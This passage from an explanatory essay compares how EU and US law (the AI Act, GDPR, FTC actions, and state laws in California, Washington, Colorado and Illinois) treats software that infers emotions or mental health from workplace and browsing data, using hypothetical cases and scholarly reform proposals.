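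The last row closes an obvious loophole, since an employer could describe almost any monitoring of moods as care for its staff's health.

Ruth still has some protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice the ban doesn't cover may still be unlawful under the GDPR. If her employer's software labels her as depressed, that label is health data. Her consent would probably not be valid, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. If the software labels her only as "irritable", the label describes a feeling and may not count as health data.

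In December 2026, only part of the AI Act applies. The ban has been in force since February 2025. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition where it is allowed have had to tell the people exposed to it, so the call centre must inform its customers. Most other uses of emotion recognition count as "high-risk" and carry duties such as documentation, risk management and human oversight. Software that evaluates employees is also high-risk, even if it reads only text. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Negotiators provisionally agreed on amendments to the Act on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By July, Stan (2026) was reporting in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that the EU's deregulation drive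 was delaying the Act.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the best-known federal health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. It protects a statement about someone's depression in a doctor's notes, but the same statement is usually unprotected in an advertiser's database, whether the person disclosed it or software inferred it.

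The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap through its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The BetterHelp case centered on deception because the company had promised privacy. An advertiser that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception, so the FTC has also brought unfairness claims. In 2022 it sued Kochava, a data broker, for selling location data that could reveal visits to places such as mental health clinics. In December 2024 it accused another broker, Gravy Analytics, of unfairly selling characteristics it had inferred from people's movements, including their medical decisions. The resulting orders bind only the companies concerned. Other companies can learn from them what the agency objects to, but new commissioners may choose different cases.

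California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone, including a profile reflecting the person's "psychological trends." In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose these inferences to a person who asks for their data, even if it produced them itself. But a business can usually draw an inference without permission, and the person then has to object. The right to deletion covers information that the business collected from the person, so it arguably excludes inferences the business made itself.

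Two newer California rules go further. Since August 2026, data brokers have had to process deletion requests that people submit through a single state website, and these requests also cover inferences. Since January 2026, businesses that use automated processing to infer the mental health of employees or students from systematic observation have had to assess the risks, though businesses that were already doing this have until the end of 2027. The second rule is much weaker than the European ban, but it doesn't depend on biometric data, so it would cover the software that reads Ruth's messages.

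Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, addresses inferred health data most directly. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines consumer health data to include data "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by any means, including machine learning, and counts inferring such data as collecting them. A company therefore needs consent to infer a health condition, unless the inference is necessary for something the person requested. Selling the result requires a separate signed authorisation, and people can sue over violations. The Act exempts information used in certain kinds of public or peer-reviewed research.

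The Washington State Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* gives the example of a retailer that, according to media reports in 2012, assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. The score is protected, even though lotion and vitamins are ordinary purchases, because the rule depends on what the company does with the data. A shop that records the sale of lotion has no health data until it uses the sale to link the customer to a condition.

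Colorado's privacy rules also explicitly cover sensitive inferences. Companies generally need consent to use them, except for inferences about adults and teenagers when the purpose is obvious, the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, and other conditions are met. A 2025 Illinois law forbids professionals licensed to provide therapy to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. Advertisers in Illinois face no such ban, though they have less reason than therapists to act in a person's interest.

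### An advertiser at 3 a.m.

Suppose Ines spends several nights between 1 and 4 a.m. on film sites, recipe pages and a forum for people who can't sleep. An advertising firm has cookies on all these sites. Its software labels her "likely depressed" and shows her adverts for a mood supplement. She never told anyone she was depressed, and she may not be.

In the EU, the firm needs Ines's consent for the cookies and her explicit consent for the label, which is health data even if it is wrong. The same rule would apply if she had disclosed a diagnosis. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms such as social networks from targeting adverts using profiles based on special-category data, even if the user agreed, but it doesn't cover adverts on an ordinary news site. The AI Act's ban doesn't apply, because browsing data isn't biometric and Ines is neither at work nor at school.

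In Washington, the firm needs her consent before it makes the inference. In California, if the firm is large enough for the state's law to apply, it can label her without her consent, and she can then ask to see the label, limit its use or stop the firm from selling it. In a state with no privacy law, she depends on the FTC deciding to act.

| Where Ines lives | Must the firm ask before labelling her? | Can she see the label? | Can she have it deleted? |
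|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington | Yes, unless she requested a service that needs it | Yes | Yes |
| California | No | Yes | Uncertain, but yes if the firm is a registered data broker |
| A state without a privacy law | No | No | No |

To use these rights in any of the four places, she has to find out that the firm exists, and a supplement advert looks the same whether the firm chose it because of a label or by chance. The firm could also show her the same advert if its software labelled her "awake and lonely" instead, but then Europe's strict rule might not apply, and Washington's would depend on whether loneliness counts as a health condition.

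### Rules for inferences themselves

Because protection depends so much on how a company describes its inferences, some scholars want rules on inference itself. In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why it is acceptable to draw the inference from these data, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences.

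This would cover moods as well as illnesses, and it would make companies publish the kind of evidence researchers already report. Setting the standard of reliability is harder. If a regulator required at least half of all flags to be right, both the Facebook model and a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more would fail at a base rate of 10%, and the rule would ban a questionnaire that doctors use every day. The standard would therefore have to depend on what a flag leads to, so regulators would have to judge many uses one at a time.

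An accuracy requirement could also encourage more surveillance. A company needs people's diagnoses or questionnaire scores to prove that a depression model works, and it needs to know users' race to prove that the model works for Black users. Better evidence also would not make every use acceptable.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that the law should abandon special categories of data. Since software can deduce sensitive facts from ordinary data, he thinks the law should look at the harm and risk of a particular use. The Digital Services Act's limit on adverts partly follows this approach, because it bans a use of data rather than its possession, though it still relies on the special categories. A rule against using any inferred mental state in hiring would protect Ruth whether the software read her messages or timed her typing. However, the rule would be hard to enforce, because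 Ruth would have to show that a hidden score influenced the decision, whereas a consent rule can apply as soon as the company creates the score.

Companies object that strict rules would also block helpful uses. Facebook has kept its suicide alerts out of the EU because of data protection law, so if the alerts save lives, people there go without that protection. The objection is stronger for emergencies, when asking for consent first may be impossible, than for services people choose, where they can consent.

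In the United States, laws that restrict these inferences may also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and treated creating and sharing information as speech. An advertiser could argue that its opinion that Ines is depressed is speech too. Washington's consent rule may be easier to defend than Vermont's law because it applies to consumers' own health conditions and doesn't single out marketing, but a company could still challenge it.
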